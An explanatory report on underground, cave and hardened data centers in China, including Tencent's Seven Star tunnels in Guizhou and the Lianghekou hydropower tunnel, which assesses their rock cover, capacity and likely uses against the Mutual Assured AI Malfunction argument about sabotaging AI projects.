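# Underground, cave and hardened data centers in China

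## What it means to harden a data center

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Most stand above ground and look like warehouses, but the internet company Tencent keeps servers in tunnels in the southwestern province of Guizhou, and other Chinese facilities occupy hillsides and caves. Some of the country's large computing centers also share sites or users with the military. Rock that protects a room from bombs could in principle protect an AI project from a rival government. How well it does so depends partly on engineering, because a data center can fail in many places besides the computer room.

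Outside China, underground data centers are a niche. District Energy's *Bunkers, Mines, and Caverns* (2026) traces them mainly to the reuse of retired mines and bunkers in North America and Northern Europe. After drone strikes on several Amazon sites in 2026, the industry newsletter Data Center Richness called underground data centers expensive and unsuited to many operators and places.

### The parts of a data center

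Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites from satellite images and permits, counts nearby buildings as one AI data center if they have a common owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 km. By this definition, a tunnel and a surface campus (ordinary buildings above ground) can belong to the same data center, so a capacity figure for the whole is a poor guide to the capacity inside the hill.

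The computers are built from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations in parallel. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a server typically holds four to eight GPUs, servers fill racks, several racks make a pod, and a further network joins the pods across the site. Some designs pack the chips more tightly. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over 2 meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a non-AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A training cluster is a large group of GPUs linked to train one model together. AI companies use hundreds of thousands of GPUs for training, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

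All of this needs a lot of electricity. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) works through the case of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that have become a common unit for counting AI hardware. The chips alone draw about 70 megawatts, and the rest of the servers and the network switches bring the total to roughly 150 megawatts. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) lists the equipment that delivers this power: grid connections, transformers, switchgear, uninterruptible power supplies and backup generators. The uninterruptible power supplies, usually batteries, provide power during an outage until the generators start.

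Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which has to be removed from the facility in a process called heat rejection. In a modern AI data center, liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Chillers then move the heat into the outside air, either directly with fans or through cooling towers in which water evaporates. Epoch AI notes that the equipment for this last stage has to sit outdoors because it releases hot air or water vapor. An underground site can therefore put its racks inside the rock but normally has to keep this equipment outside.

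The network also requires a dense and exact layout, because copper cables between racks work up to about 3 meters and the optical cables that serve the first layer of switches reach roughly 50 meters. Teague and colleagues cite a design for 8,192 GPUs that needs 256 switches in its first layer and 36 more to connect those switches to one another.

Training uses all these parts at once. Each chip does its share of a step and exchanges results with the others before the next step begins, so one faulty machine can hold up thousands. When Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues point out that many common repairs are manual, such as reseating a connector or cleaning a fiber. A cluster therefore needs access for staff as well as power and cooling.

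A data center can keep working longer without some of its systems than others. If it loses grid power, it can run on its generators until the fuel runs out. A cooling failure usually leaves less time. According to Better Buildings Solution Center's *Iron Mountain Data Centers*, a case study on a US Department of Energy website, most sites aim to store only minutes' worth of chilled water in case the chillers fail. The underground site it describes, in Boyers, Pennsylvania, draws on a reservoir and has no such limit. If a cluster loses its internal network, its servers could still run small jobs, but they cannot train a large model together. The external network cable probably matters less for training than for serving users, at least if the training data is already on site.

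### Concealment, remoteness, rock cover and hardening

Accounts of "secret" or "bombproof" data centers tend to run four separate properties together.

Concealment makes a facility, or its purpose, harder to identify, and a site can be chosen for that reason alone. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government trying to evade a treaty limit on AI development would more likely put its computers underground or inside a disguised industrial building than on the seabed. Disguising a building does not make it harder to damage. Large sites are also hard to keep hidden. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts identify AI data centers in satellite images partly by their cooling equipment and backup generators, and a large data center in a tunnel would need both.

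Remoteness, meaning distance from cities, coasts or borders, offers some protection. In a 2026 analysis for the Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College observe that most American and Chinese data centers will sit inside their own country's borders, which shields them from all but the most aggressive attacks. But remoteness can serve other purposes, such as getting cheap power or keeping a possible target away from a city, and it does not strengthen a building against a weapon that reaches it.

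Rock cover is the thickness of rock above an underground room, measured in meters. The US National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) sets the boundary between shallow and deep facilities at 20 meters of soil or rock above the working space. The same study puts many underground command complexes and missile tunnels much deeper, at 100 to 400 meters.

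Hardening, the broadest of the four, covers any physical measure that makes a facility harder to damage, including rock cover, blast doors and thick walls. It does not require going underground. The War Zone's *Hardened Structures, Nets For Drone Defense Front And Center* reported that Pentagon guidance issued in early 2026 recommended netting and cables to protect infrastructure from drones. The National Research Council reserves the word "hardened" for deliberately strengthened structures, which would exclude a disused limestone mine. That seems too narrow for data centers, since rock overhead gives the same protection whether or not the mine was dug for that purpose. Hardening applies to individual parts of a facility, so a data center whose computer hall lies under 50 meters of granite is not hardened as a whole if its transformers stand in a fenced yard outside.

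### Caves, tunnels, basements and bunkers

"Underground" covers several kinds of space, and they differ in how much protection they offer.

Water or another geological process hollows out a natural cave, such as Mammoth Cave in Kentucky, and determines its shape and roof. Trade writers use the word loosely. Data Center Knowledge's *The Data Bunker Boomlet* places Iron Mountain's Pennsylvania facility in a "limestone cave" 220 feet down, but it is in a former limestone mine, as SmartData Collective's *New Underground Data Center Trend Takes Hold* says, citing Data Center Knowledge. The same mistake would matter more at a Chinese site, where "cave" could suggest either an existing space adapted cheaply or a purpose-built military-style tunnel.

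The builders of an excavated tunnel or mine choose its dimensions and often its depth. Lefdal, a former mine in Norway, is now a data center with four levels of computer halls. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* reports plans for a fifth level and a total of 200 megawatts. Enlarging such a site is slow because it can require more drilling and blasting, according to TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers*.

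A basement's roof is the floor slab of the building above. Builders can reinforce a basement heavily. One example in the National Research Council study is a two-level command post under a six-story army headquarters, with overhead protection equivalent to 4.1 meters of reinforced concrete, far more than an ordinary office basement has.

A deep bunker combines excavation with protective design. Among data centers, the usual example is Pionen in Stockholm, which the Swedish internet provider Bahnhof opened in 2008 in a former nuclear bunker 30 meters underground, according to *The Art of the Data Center* (Alger, 2012). It narrowly qualifies as deep under the 20-meter rule, but its builders designed it for Cold War civil defense, well before modern penetrating bombs (bombs that pass through earth, rock or concrete before they explode).

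### Two ways to disable a data center

An attacker can disable a data center, or stop it from computing, by destroying its equipment or cutting off something the equipment needs. Military planners use the term "functional defeat" for denying or disrupting the use of a buried site for some period without destroying it outright, according to an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on a US Air Force research request. Vogt and Kollars note that data centers depend on local power, water and data lines, which an attacker can also target.

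The two outcomes differ most in how long they last, because destroyed chips need replacing, while an interrupted cluster with undamaged chips can resume when its power or cooling returns. Cluster operators have a lot of practice at resuming. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok's Chinese owner does it. The software saves checkpoints, copies of the model's state partway through training. After a fault, it removes the suspect machines, brings in spares, loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the lost work. ByteDance logged more than 44,000 failures across its training jobs in three months, yet one job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of a three-month run doing productive work.

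These were ordinary faults that affected a few machines at a time, and the method works only if the rest of the cluster survives. ByteDance stores its fast checkpoints on other machines in the same cluster, so a strike that destroyed the cluster would destroy the checkpoints too, unless the company also kept a copy elsewhere. Wan and colleagues also note that at this scale there are not enough spare machines to replace all the hardware a job uses. Even in peacetime, operators can copy a model's state far more easily than they can duplicate the cluster that trains it.

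Protecting stored data is different from protecting the ability to compute, because a company could keep all its models underground and still lose the cluster it needs to train new ones. Many Western bunker sites protect only stored data. Companies pay to keep records, backups or a recovery site under rock. Fortune (2017) described two data centers, nicknamed the Swiss Fort Knox, that SIAG Secure Infostore operates in former military bunkers under the Alps. A model checkpoint often runs to terabytes, which would fit in part of one rack. Training datasets can reach petabytes (thousands of terabytes), according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), but storing even those takes only a small fraction of the power and cooling of a 150-megawatt cluster.

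### Why governments might care

The strategic argument about attacks on AI computing owes much to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state developing AI far beyond human ability would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would try to disable the project first. If every major power expects this, each has reason to hold back. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

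Their example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as tampering that degrades a training run, and then to open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. Only broader hostilities rank above physical strikes on those facilities, and the paper calls such strikes "likely unnecessary". Hardening matters here because MAIM rests on the assumption that AI projects are easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that burying a very large data center would be slow and costly and would leave it open to hackers and insiders. They also worry that rumors of such a project could alarm a rival, and they favor formal understandings between states not to attempt it, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defenses.

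### Three questions for each Chinese site

A data center built inside rock could hold backup storage, ordinary cloud servers, a scientific supercomputer or a training cluster. Chip counts would be enough to tell which, but operators seldom publish them for a single hall, so power and cooling capacity are often the best available clue.

A photograph of a tunnel mouth shows only that a tunnel exists. Better evidence of protection would be a stated thickness of rock, a description of the doors, or a rating under China's civil air-defense standard, which sets graded building rules for shelters meant to withstand specified weapon effects. It also matters whether the protection extends to the power supply and the cooling plant.

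Analysts usually measure AI capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the hardware's performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that customers worldwide had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, with about 2.5 million in 13 large American data centers. A site with 100,000 H100s would hold about 0.7 percent of the worldwide total. It is fairer to compare a Chinese tunnel with China's own stock, which is smaller, so the same cluster would be a larger share.

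## Tencent's tunnels and Huawei's campus in Guizhou

Guizhou, the province where Tencent has its tunnels, is mountainous, landlocked and one of China's poorest. In 2014 its government created Gui'an New Area, a development zone beside the provincial capital, Guiyang, and began filling it with data centers. By July 2024 the zone had attracted 20, according to China Daily's *Gui'an pioneers in sustainable development of data centers* (2024). Tencent named its site Seven Star, or Qixing in Chinese. The telecoms company Huawei has its largest data center nearby, and Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, built a much smaller tunnel for servers in Guiyang.

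### Five tunnels in a hillside

In 2018 Chinese state television showed five entrances side by side in a hill about 100 meters high. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported at the time that each was roughly 15 meters tall and had two floors. Tencent has more than 30,000 square meters of tunnel space behind them.

Most of Tencent's underground space, and perhaps all of it, is excavated tunnel, although many accounts call it caves. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, said that the company was digging, and the Guiyang city government credits the contractors with excavating the tunnels in four months, in an article published by China Daily as *Gui'an's Tencent Qixing Data Center wins National Quality Engineering Award* (2024). Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) describes the design as "inspired by" caves, while Data Center Dynamics described a mix of new excavation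 and natural caves.

Construction began in September 2017, and trial operation started on May 28, 2018, according to Jiefei Liu, who covered the opening for the technology news site TechNode. The builders finished in July 2020, less than three years after they started. The Guiyang government puts the investment at 820 million yuan, a little under $120 million, though it is unclear whether that includes servers. The project was quick, but it is too small by AI standards to be strong evidence against Hendrycks and colleagues' view that burying a very large data center would be slow and costly.

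Factory assembly explains some of the speed. Tencent uses its own modular design, the T-Block, in which the power, cooling and server units arrive ready-made and workers stack them on site. Vertiv, the equipment supplier that fitted out the tunnels, describes the process in its case study *腾讯贵安七星T-Block数据中心*. Its engineers scanned the tunnels with lasers, designed the installation on a digital model, and chose container sizes that suited both the tunnels and the trucks. Factories installed racks, switchgear and power equipment in the containers before shipping them.

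Vertiv also supplied the cooling units, which are indirect evaporative coolers. Outside air takes heat from the server-room air through a heat exchanger, without the two mixing, and evaporating water adds cooling when needed. Tencent expected cold outside air to be enough for about 70 percent of the year.

Operators measure a data center's energy efficiency by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total electricity use divided by what its computers use, so a perfect score is 1.0. Xinhua reports that a ministry inspection found a maximum PUE of about 1.1 at Seven Star, and gives an average of 1.73 for most new Chinese data centers. However, Vertiv gives 1.10 as the design's lowest value, and *貴州省におけるビッグデータ産業の発展と展望* (林, 2020), a report on a visit for Japan's Aichi Prefecture, gives 1.3 or less. The 1.1 is therefore probably the site's lowest PUE rather than its highest.

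### How much of the site is underground

Published figures for the area of the whole site differ. Liu and Xinhua give 470,000 square meters, while Shine's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou* gives about 513,000, which matches Vertiv's figure of 770 mu (a mu is a Chinese unit equal to a fifteenth of a hectare). The Guiyang government gives 776 mu, or about 517,000 square meters.

Growth of the site cannot explain the gap, because Liu and Shine both reported on the start of trial operation in May 2018. The smaller figure may leave out some of the land, such as slopes or roads, but none of these accounts explains the difference. The Aichi report gives a third figure, 928 mu (about 62 hectares), for the site after three planned phases of construction.

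The choice of figure hardly matters for judging protection, because the tunnel space equals about 6 percent of the site either way. The tunnels take up an even smaller share of the land if the 30,000 square meters include both of their floors.

Seven Star can hold 300,000 servers, one-sixth of them inside the tunnels, according to Xinhua. That is 50,000 servers, which matches the Guiyang government's figure for the tunnel project. Vertiv also lists a data center outside the tunnels, which fits this split, and an area for research and staff housing.

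Some writers have mistakenly said that all 300,000 servers are underground. *Small and Close or Big and Far Away* (Zhang, 2024), an essay on Guizhou's data industry, makes this claim but cites the Xinhua article that puts only a sixth of them there.

Both numbers are capacities, and Tencent may have installed fewer machines. The Aichi report mentions an eventual total of 4 million servers, which is hard to believe for one site. However, CnTechPost's *Tencent unveils mega data center capable of housing 1 million servers* (2020) covers a data center with room for twenty times as many servers as the tunnels.

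Tencent does not appear to have published the tunnels' power consumption. As a rough estimate, 50,000 ordinary servers would draw 15 to 25 megawatts, assuming 300 to 500 watts each. That server load is between a tenth and a sixth of what a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws. Cooling and other overheads would add 10 to 30 percent to the tunnels' load, going by the PUE values above.

### The "bomb shelter" label

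The "bomb shelter" label goes back at least to 2018, when Deng's South China Morning Post article, *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou*, described the unfinished complex. Data Center Dynamics wrote that the design reportedly met the highest standards of civil air defense. Vertiv's case study refers only to a "high-grade" national civil air-defense standard, without naming the grade. The Guiyang government later called Seven Star the most highly protected data center in China, but didn't give the criteria for the ranking. Vertiv, as a supplier, and the local government both have reasons to advertise the site, and neither offers a document that an outsider could check.

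A proper rating applies to a specific section of a shelter. Beijing's city government approves shelters in new building projects with a standard form, the Beijing National Defense Mobilization Office's *建设项目修建人民防空防护工程标准审查意见书*. The form has a separate row for each section, or "protective unit", with spaces for its wartime function, peacetime use, resistance grade and chemical-protection grade. One campus could therefore contain sections with different grades or none. An entry like this for Tencent's tunnels would settle much of the argument, but neither Tencent nor its contractors appear to have published one.

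The resistance grade concerns the loads that the structure must bear. *Code for design of civil air defence basement*, from China's Ministry of Construction, outlines the kinds of load. For conventional weapons, engineers calculate the blast wave in the air and the compression wave in the soil from an explosion at the ground surface. They similarly calculate the blast and ground pressure from a nuclear explosion, then check whether the roof, walls and other parts can take the load.

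These are the effects of an explosion outside the shelter. In a direct hit, the bomb may break through the structure and explode inside it, and none of the twelve headings in the code's chapter on structures deals with penetration. But the code is for basements, and rock tunnels may follow other rules. A higher grade could also, in principle, include some protection from direct hits. An outsider who doesn't know Seven Star's grade cannot tell from the term "high-grade" whether it has that protection.

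A tunnel's doors have to be assessed separately. *人民防空防护设备（防护门类）通用技术要求* (2024), the technical requirements for protective doors from China's National Civil Air Defense Office, includes three loading tests of a door's resistance. One uses a shock tube, which sends a pressure wave down a pipe. The requirements cover projects that received planning permission from January 2025 onward, so they came too late for Tencent's tunnels. The public evidence for Seven Star's doors is much weaker than such tests would provide. Data Center Dynamics mentions large red metal gates meant to survive most disasters and attacks.

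The thickness of rock overhead is also unknown. The hill's height of 100 meters is only an upper limit, because the thickness above each room depends on the level of the tunnel floor and the shape of the slope. Some rooms may well exceed the National Research Council's 20-meter threshold for a deep facility, but this is a guess without a measurement.

Vertiv did all the electrical and ventilation work inside the tunnels, and according to its case study, the core equipment is there too. The published descriptions do not cover the grid supply or backup generators, so it is also unclear how far the protection extends beyond the computer rooms.

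"Bomb shelter" is a fair description of Seven Star if the term means a place with some protection against blast. No public evidence shows that the site could withstand penetrating bombs.

Seven Star is hardened to an unknown degree, but it is hardly concealed. Vertiv lists "high concealment" among the site's main features, and Ma said that mountains could hide data centers, but the Aichi visitor, 林, found that the tunnels stood out even from the zone's main road. Tencent had also let state television film the construction, and it teased the project on April 1, 2018 with a joke announcement of an "AI Ecological Goose Factory" in Guizhou.

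### What the tunnels hold

Ma said in 2018 that Tencent would keep its "best, most vital data" in the tunnels. Shine described the site as a disaster-recovery backup, which Tencent could use to restore data or services after losing another data center. The Guiyang government used the same term six years later. A site could fit either description without much computing power.

The way Tencent runs the site also suits storage. Both Shine and Vertiv report that it needs no staff for day-to-day operation, which would be difficult for a large training cluster because it needs frequent manual repairs.

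Accounts of Seven Star mention AI mostly in connection with security. Tencent announced facial recognition at the entrances and security robots on patrol. None of the accounts describes AI chips or model training inside the tunnels.

That leaves room for doubt, because most of the detail dates from the site's launch and Gui'an has changed since then. Data Centre Magazine's *Will Guizhou Emerge as China's AI Data Centre Powerhouse?* describes a shift in the area from storage toward computing, with priority for AI. It cites local power bureau figures showing that electricity use by big data centers in Gui'an rose more than 517 percent in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. Tencent could have replaced some of its older servers with AI hardware during this expansion, but the figures do not separate operators.

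The Gui'an zone's total computing power limits how much AI hardware Tencent's tunnels could have held in mid-2024. The zone then had 95,800 AI chips with a combined speed of 30.7 exaflops, or 30.7 quintillion calculations per second, according to China Daily. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about one quadrillion calculations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. If the Gui'an figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals roughly 31,000 H100s. That total covered all 20 data centers in the zone, so Tencent's tunnels had less unless no other site had AI chips.

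If Tencent cleared out the existing servers, 15 to 25 megawatts could power 10,000 to 17,000 H100s, at about 1.5 kilowatts per H100 including the rest of the server and the network. The top of that range is about the size of Meta's Llama 3 cluster but far below what AI companies now use for training. The tunnels' air cooling would also make dense AI racks harder to install. Nobody has reported such a conversion, and backup storage remains the best-supported account of what the tunnels are for.

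### Huawei's cave plan

In 2018 Huawei seemed to be planning an underground data center like Tencent's. The state television report on Seven Star also mentioned a similar Huawei facility and showed a nearby hill where construction had not visibly begun. In March of that year, the Guizhou government had written on the social network Weibo that Huawei planned to build in the province's karst caves, which form when water dissolves rock. Data Center Dynamics reported both the television coverage and the Weibo post.

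Huawei's data center is above ground. It began operating on December 20, 2021, after five years of construction, and has an eventual capacity of 1 million servers, according to China Services Info's *Huawei opens data center in Southwest China's Guizhou* (2021). Huawei built it to look like an old European town. When Zhang visited in May 2023, he noticed that the windows were air vents, noisy with fans, and that a waterfall and moat carried heat away from the machines. Journalists from the news agency AFP visited in July 2026, and their article *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes a clock tower, a multi-arched bridge and a permanent low hum.

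Baxtel's commercial directory entry, *Huawei Global Yun Data Center*, lists 51 buildings in the first phase, nine of them data center buildings. It is a weaker source than the visitors' accounts and dates the opening a year too early, but it also describes a surface campus.

None of these accounts mentions an underground hall. Huawei may have dropped the cave plan, or officials may have used "caves" loosely for a project always meant for the surface. The finished campus is on a forested hill, so the television footage could have shown part of its future site. That is uncertain, since Xinhua had already reported in 2017 that Huawei was building a data center in the area. Visitors could have missed a small underground room, but the evidence for one is an announced plan and pictures of an untouched hill, so Huawei probably never built it.

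Later descriptions of the campus could revive the confusion. China Daily's *Exploring Huawei Cloud* (2025) calls it "heavily protected" and describes the protection as "advanced technologies and multi-layered security measures". These might keep out intruders, but they are not evidence of rock cover or thick walls.

### Foxconn's tunnel

Foxconn's tunnel was part of an industrial park in Guiyang and had room for 12 container data centers with 504 servers each, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. That makes 6,048 servers, about an eighth of the number in Tencent's tunnels. Foxconn designed the tunnel around the local wind, temperature, humidity and geology so that it would not need extra air conditioning. The company claimed that the tunnel used 30 to 35 percent less power than an average data center.

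The report describes a tunnel designed to save energy and makes no claim about bombs or civil air defense. Guiyang's government was looking for sites for two more tunnels at the time, but it is unclear whether they were built.

The earlier assumption of 300 to 500 watts per server gives a rough idea of how much of the three companies' capacity is in tunnels. The loads below are calculated as if each site were full, and AI servers would draw far more power.

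| Facility | Placement | Server capacity | Estimated load when full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, tunnels | Underground | 50,000 | 15–25 MW |
| Tencent, rest of Seven Star | Outside the tunnels | 250,000 | 75–125 MW |
| Huawei campus | Surface | 1,000,000 (eventual) | 300–500 MW |
| Foxconn tunnel | Underground | 6,048 | 2–3 MW |

The tunnels account for about 56,000 of roughly 1.3 million server places, a little over 4 percent.

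### Why companies build in Guizhou

Cheap electricity is a large part of Guizhou's attraction. A data center there can spend about 58 percent less on power than the same facility on China's southeastern coast, according to Xinhua. The chief engineer of the province's big-data agency put the annual saving for 10,000 standard racks at 130 million yuan, or about $18.6 million. An official of the development zone told the Aichi visitor that the savings would pay for a second data center within ten years, though this claim sounds promotional.

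Guiyang's average temperature is about 15 degrees Celsius, so operators can use outside air for much of their cooling. The province is also away from the major earthquake zones.

Government support lowers the cost further. Guizhou has offered data center companies tax breaks and discounted electricity. Bingchun Meng, a professor at the London School of Economics who has done fieldwork in the province, also mentions cheap land leases in LSE's *The hidden production line behind AI*. She describes the local data industry as "heavily subsidised by the state". AFP reported that the province's spending on infrastructure and incentives has left it with one of the heaviest debt burdens in China.

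National policy also encourages building data centers in Guizhou. In February 2022 the central government started work on eight national computing hubs, including one in Guizhou, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in full swing in SW China's Guizhou* (2023). The program, called Eastern Data, Western Computing, moves data processing for the crowded coast to inland regions. China also wants data centers to get 80 percent of their power from renewable sources by the end of the decade. An analyst at the energy consultancy Rystad told AFP that this favors regions such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where new data centers can absorb surplus wind and solar power.

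All of this explains Tencent's choice of Guizhou better than its choice to build in tunnels. Huawei's campus is above ground, with the same climate and much the same power supply, and Baxtel lists the campus's PUE as 1.12, almost equal to Tencent's best figure. If that is right, the rock saves Tencent little energy, and its main benefits are more likely to be physical protection and the publicity that came with it.

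Distance from the coast limits what companies can usefully do in the province. Local officials told Meng that the plan for Guizhou to process the wealthy coastal cities' data was failing as those cities built their own data centers. Zhang warns that without data in active use, much of the new capacity could become remote "cold storage" for files that people rarely open.

A backup site like Tencent's tunnels can tolerate that distance, and so can AI training, which does not have to respond to users in real time. But companies that want cheap inland power for training have little reason to build underground. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's surface campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia already holds an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and can supply its computers with 170 megawatts, several times the estimated load in Tencent's tunnels.

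## The Lianghekou tunnel and the surface campuses of Ulanqab

Tencent dug its tunnels before AI chips came to dominate data center construction. A newer underground site, at the Lianghekou hydropower plant in the mountains of western Sichuan, has held AI hardware from the start. It opened in December 2025 in tunnels left over from building the dam. Eight months later, the energy technology company Envision opened a surface campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, about 1,400 times Lianghekou's load.

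### Six modules inside a mountain

The Lianghekou center sits 2,800 meters above sea level, and its six modules hold 2,000 Chinese-made chips, according to People's Daily Online's *China pioneers green computing in hydropower mountain tunnel*. It occupies a tunnel that construction crews dug while building the hydropower plant and would otherwise have filled in, although the headline of CGTN's *China launches high-altitude cavern intelligent computing center* (2025) calls it a cavern.

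Two state-owned companies, Yalong River Hydropower Development and the Sichuan branch of China Telecom, built the center. Yalong, part of the investment group SDIC, runs the power plant. The companies launched the project in March 2025 and had it running nine months later, partly because the tunnels already existed.

The altitude seems to have caused more trouble than the rock. In *智算中心“安家”水电站隧洞*, the original Chinese report for the *People's Daily*, 游 (2026) quotes the plant's head of operations, Liu Yuanshou, as saying that thin air weakens electrical insulation, makes arcing more likely and reduces the capacity of electrical equipment. The engineers therefore sealed and pressurized the modules to recreate lowland conditions. To check that the climate in the tunnels was steady, small teams carrying oxygen walked about 3 kilometers in and took readings every two hours.

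The modules draw about 1.4 megawatts of electricity. CGTN reports that 0.2 of every 1.2 kilowatt-hours goes to cooling, lighting and other support, so the computers draw a little under 1.2 megawatts. That could power about 800 H100s, at 1.5 kilowatts each. Chinese chips generally do less work per watt than the H100, so the center's computing capacity is probably lower. Meta's Llama 3 cluster was at least 20 times as large.

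The center has several kinds of users. Wang Wensong, the hydropower plant's executive deputy director, said the center began working with the Chinese Academy of Sciences as soon as it was finished. It helps analyze data from LHAASO, a cosmic-ray observatory hundreds of kilometers away. The hydropower company uses some of the chips to develop models for forecasting weather and running its plants. China Telecom uses the center for its own systems and also offers computing to outside customers, such as universities and local governments. None of this requires a large training cluster, and no published account mentions a military user.

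### The operators' reasons

Wang gave 游 several reasons for choosing the site. Electricity is plentiful and cheap, the tunnels stay at about 5 degrees Celsius, and the dam is highly resistant to earthquakes. The center can also share the power station's "high-grade" security. Wang also said that the tunnels lie several hundred meters deep, while the English version refers only to "deep tunnels".

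Wang mentioned the depth while explaining that a computing center has to be safe and stable, but did not mention bombs, war or civil air defense. When the center opened, the state broadcaster CCTV said it could withstand natural hazards including earthquakes and heavy rain, and linked the shared security to data protection. The operators' stated reasons therefore do not include military protection. State companies might not disclose such a motive, but the stated reasons are enough to explain a small project in tunnels that cost nothing to dig.

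The rock still offers protection, whatever the motive. Several hundred meters of cover far exceeds the National Research Council's 20-meter threshold for a deep facility and is roughly comparable to that of many command complexes in its study. Tencent's hill is only about 100 meters high, so Lianghekou probably has much more rock cover. However, the figure is a round number from the operator, and no published account gives a thickness for each room, describes blast doors or cites a civil air-defense grade. The operators invited national media to publicize the center, so they have not tried to conceal it.

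The tunnel's constant 5 degrees makes it a convenient place to cool computers, but data centers on the surface can be at least as energy-efficient. CGTN's figures imply a PUE of 1.2 for the tunnel, and Wang's colleagues put it slightly lower. CGTN counts this among the best results in China, but Huawei's surface campus in Guizhou reportedly reaches 1.12. Sugon 8000 is a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in a single building in Zhengzhou, in central China. Its engineers immerse the hardware in a liquid that boils and carries the heat away, and they claim a PUE below 1.04, according to Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026).

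### The 240 million desktop computers

Both *People's Daily* versions compare the center's computing power to that of 240 million desktop computers. The comparison cannot be right in any useful sense, because 2,000 chips cannot deliver nearly that much computing power.

The comparison probably comes from the figure of 60 exaflops that CCTV gave at the opening. Divided among 240 million desktops, that is 250 billion calculations per second each, which is plausible for a basic office machine. Divided among 2,000 chips, it is 30 petaflops (30 quadrillion calculations per second) each, or about 30 times the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Lower-precision arithmetic can make a chip's rated speed a few times higher, but not by enough to explain the difference. The site's power draw also suggests the figure is too high, since reaching 60 exaflops would take about 60,000 H100s, which would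 draw about 90 megawatts, and Lianghekou draws 1.4.

Desktop comparisons are also arbitrary, because they depend on the computer chosen. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) equates 10,000 petaflops with five million high-performance notebooks. Each notebook would then be eight times as fast as the desktop implied by CCTV's figure, and 240 million of them would reach 480 exaflops.

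A more realistic upper limit for Lianghekou is 2 exaflops, assuming each chip matches an H100. That is about the computing power of one million of Beijing's notebooks.

### Other tunnels, basements and factories

Wang said that his company planned to repeat the model in other tunnels around Lianghekou. The hydropower plant and nearby solar farms have a combined capacity of 6 gigawatts, so electricity would not be an obstacle. But ten more centers of the same size would add only 14 megawatts of data center capacity.

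Other documented projects are also modest, and most have civilian purposes. Besides Foxconn's small tunnel in Guiyang, they include the municipal computing center in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, which has most of its computer rooms underground. *国家绿色数据中心先进经验与典型案例之三*, a set of official case studies, says the center makes full use of natural cooling and reports a PUE of 1.18 for the winter of 2023. The center is classed as a public institution, along with the data centers of tax offices and a police bureau. It was designed with underground rooms, unlike Lianghekou, which is a conversion.

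The same case studies include an idle factory in Jining, a city in the eastern province of Shandong, that the local big-data center converted to house the city's government cloud. Reusing the building shortened construction and saved money, but the servers have no rock cover. A former factory might conceal a data center better than a new campus, although Jining's government has publicized this one.

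Computing centers in former Chinese mines or civil-defense shelters are hard to find in public sources, even though China has many old tunnels, including some from the Third Front program, which moved industry inland during the Cold War. Small conversions may exist without having attracted national coverage. Engineers are interested in the idea. In *Global Practices and Development Prospects of Underground Data Centers* (2026), Bai, Yao and colleagues, who work for subsidiaries of the state-owned builder China Communications Construction, review new underground facilities and conversions around the world. They emphasize the advantages of energy efficiency and stable operation.

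The hydropower company China Three Gorges Corporation also built a data center, but apparently in ordinary buildings rather than a tunnel. It gets its electricity from the Three Gorges Dam and uses the river for cooling. Its first phase uses more than 200 million kilowatt-hours a year, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Three Gorges Group completes first phase of data center in Hubei, China*. That is an average of about 23 megawatts, or 16 times Lianghekou's load.

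### Data centers under the sea

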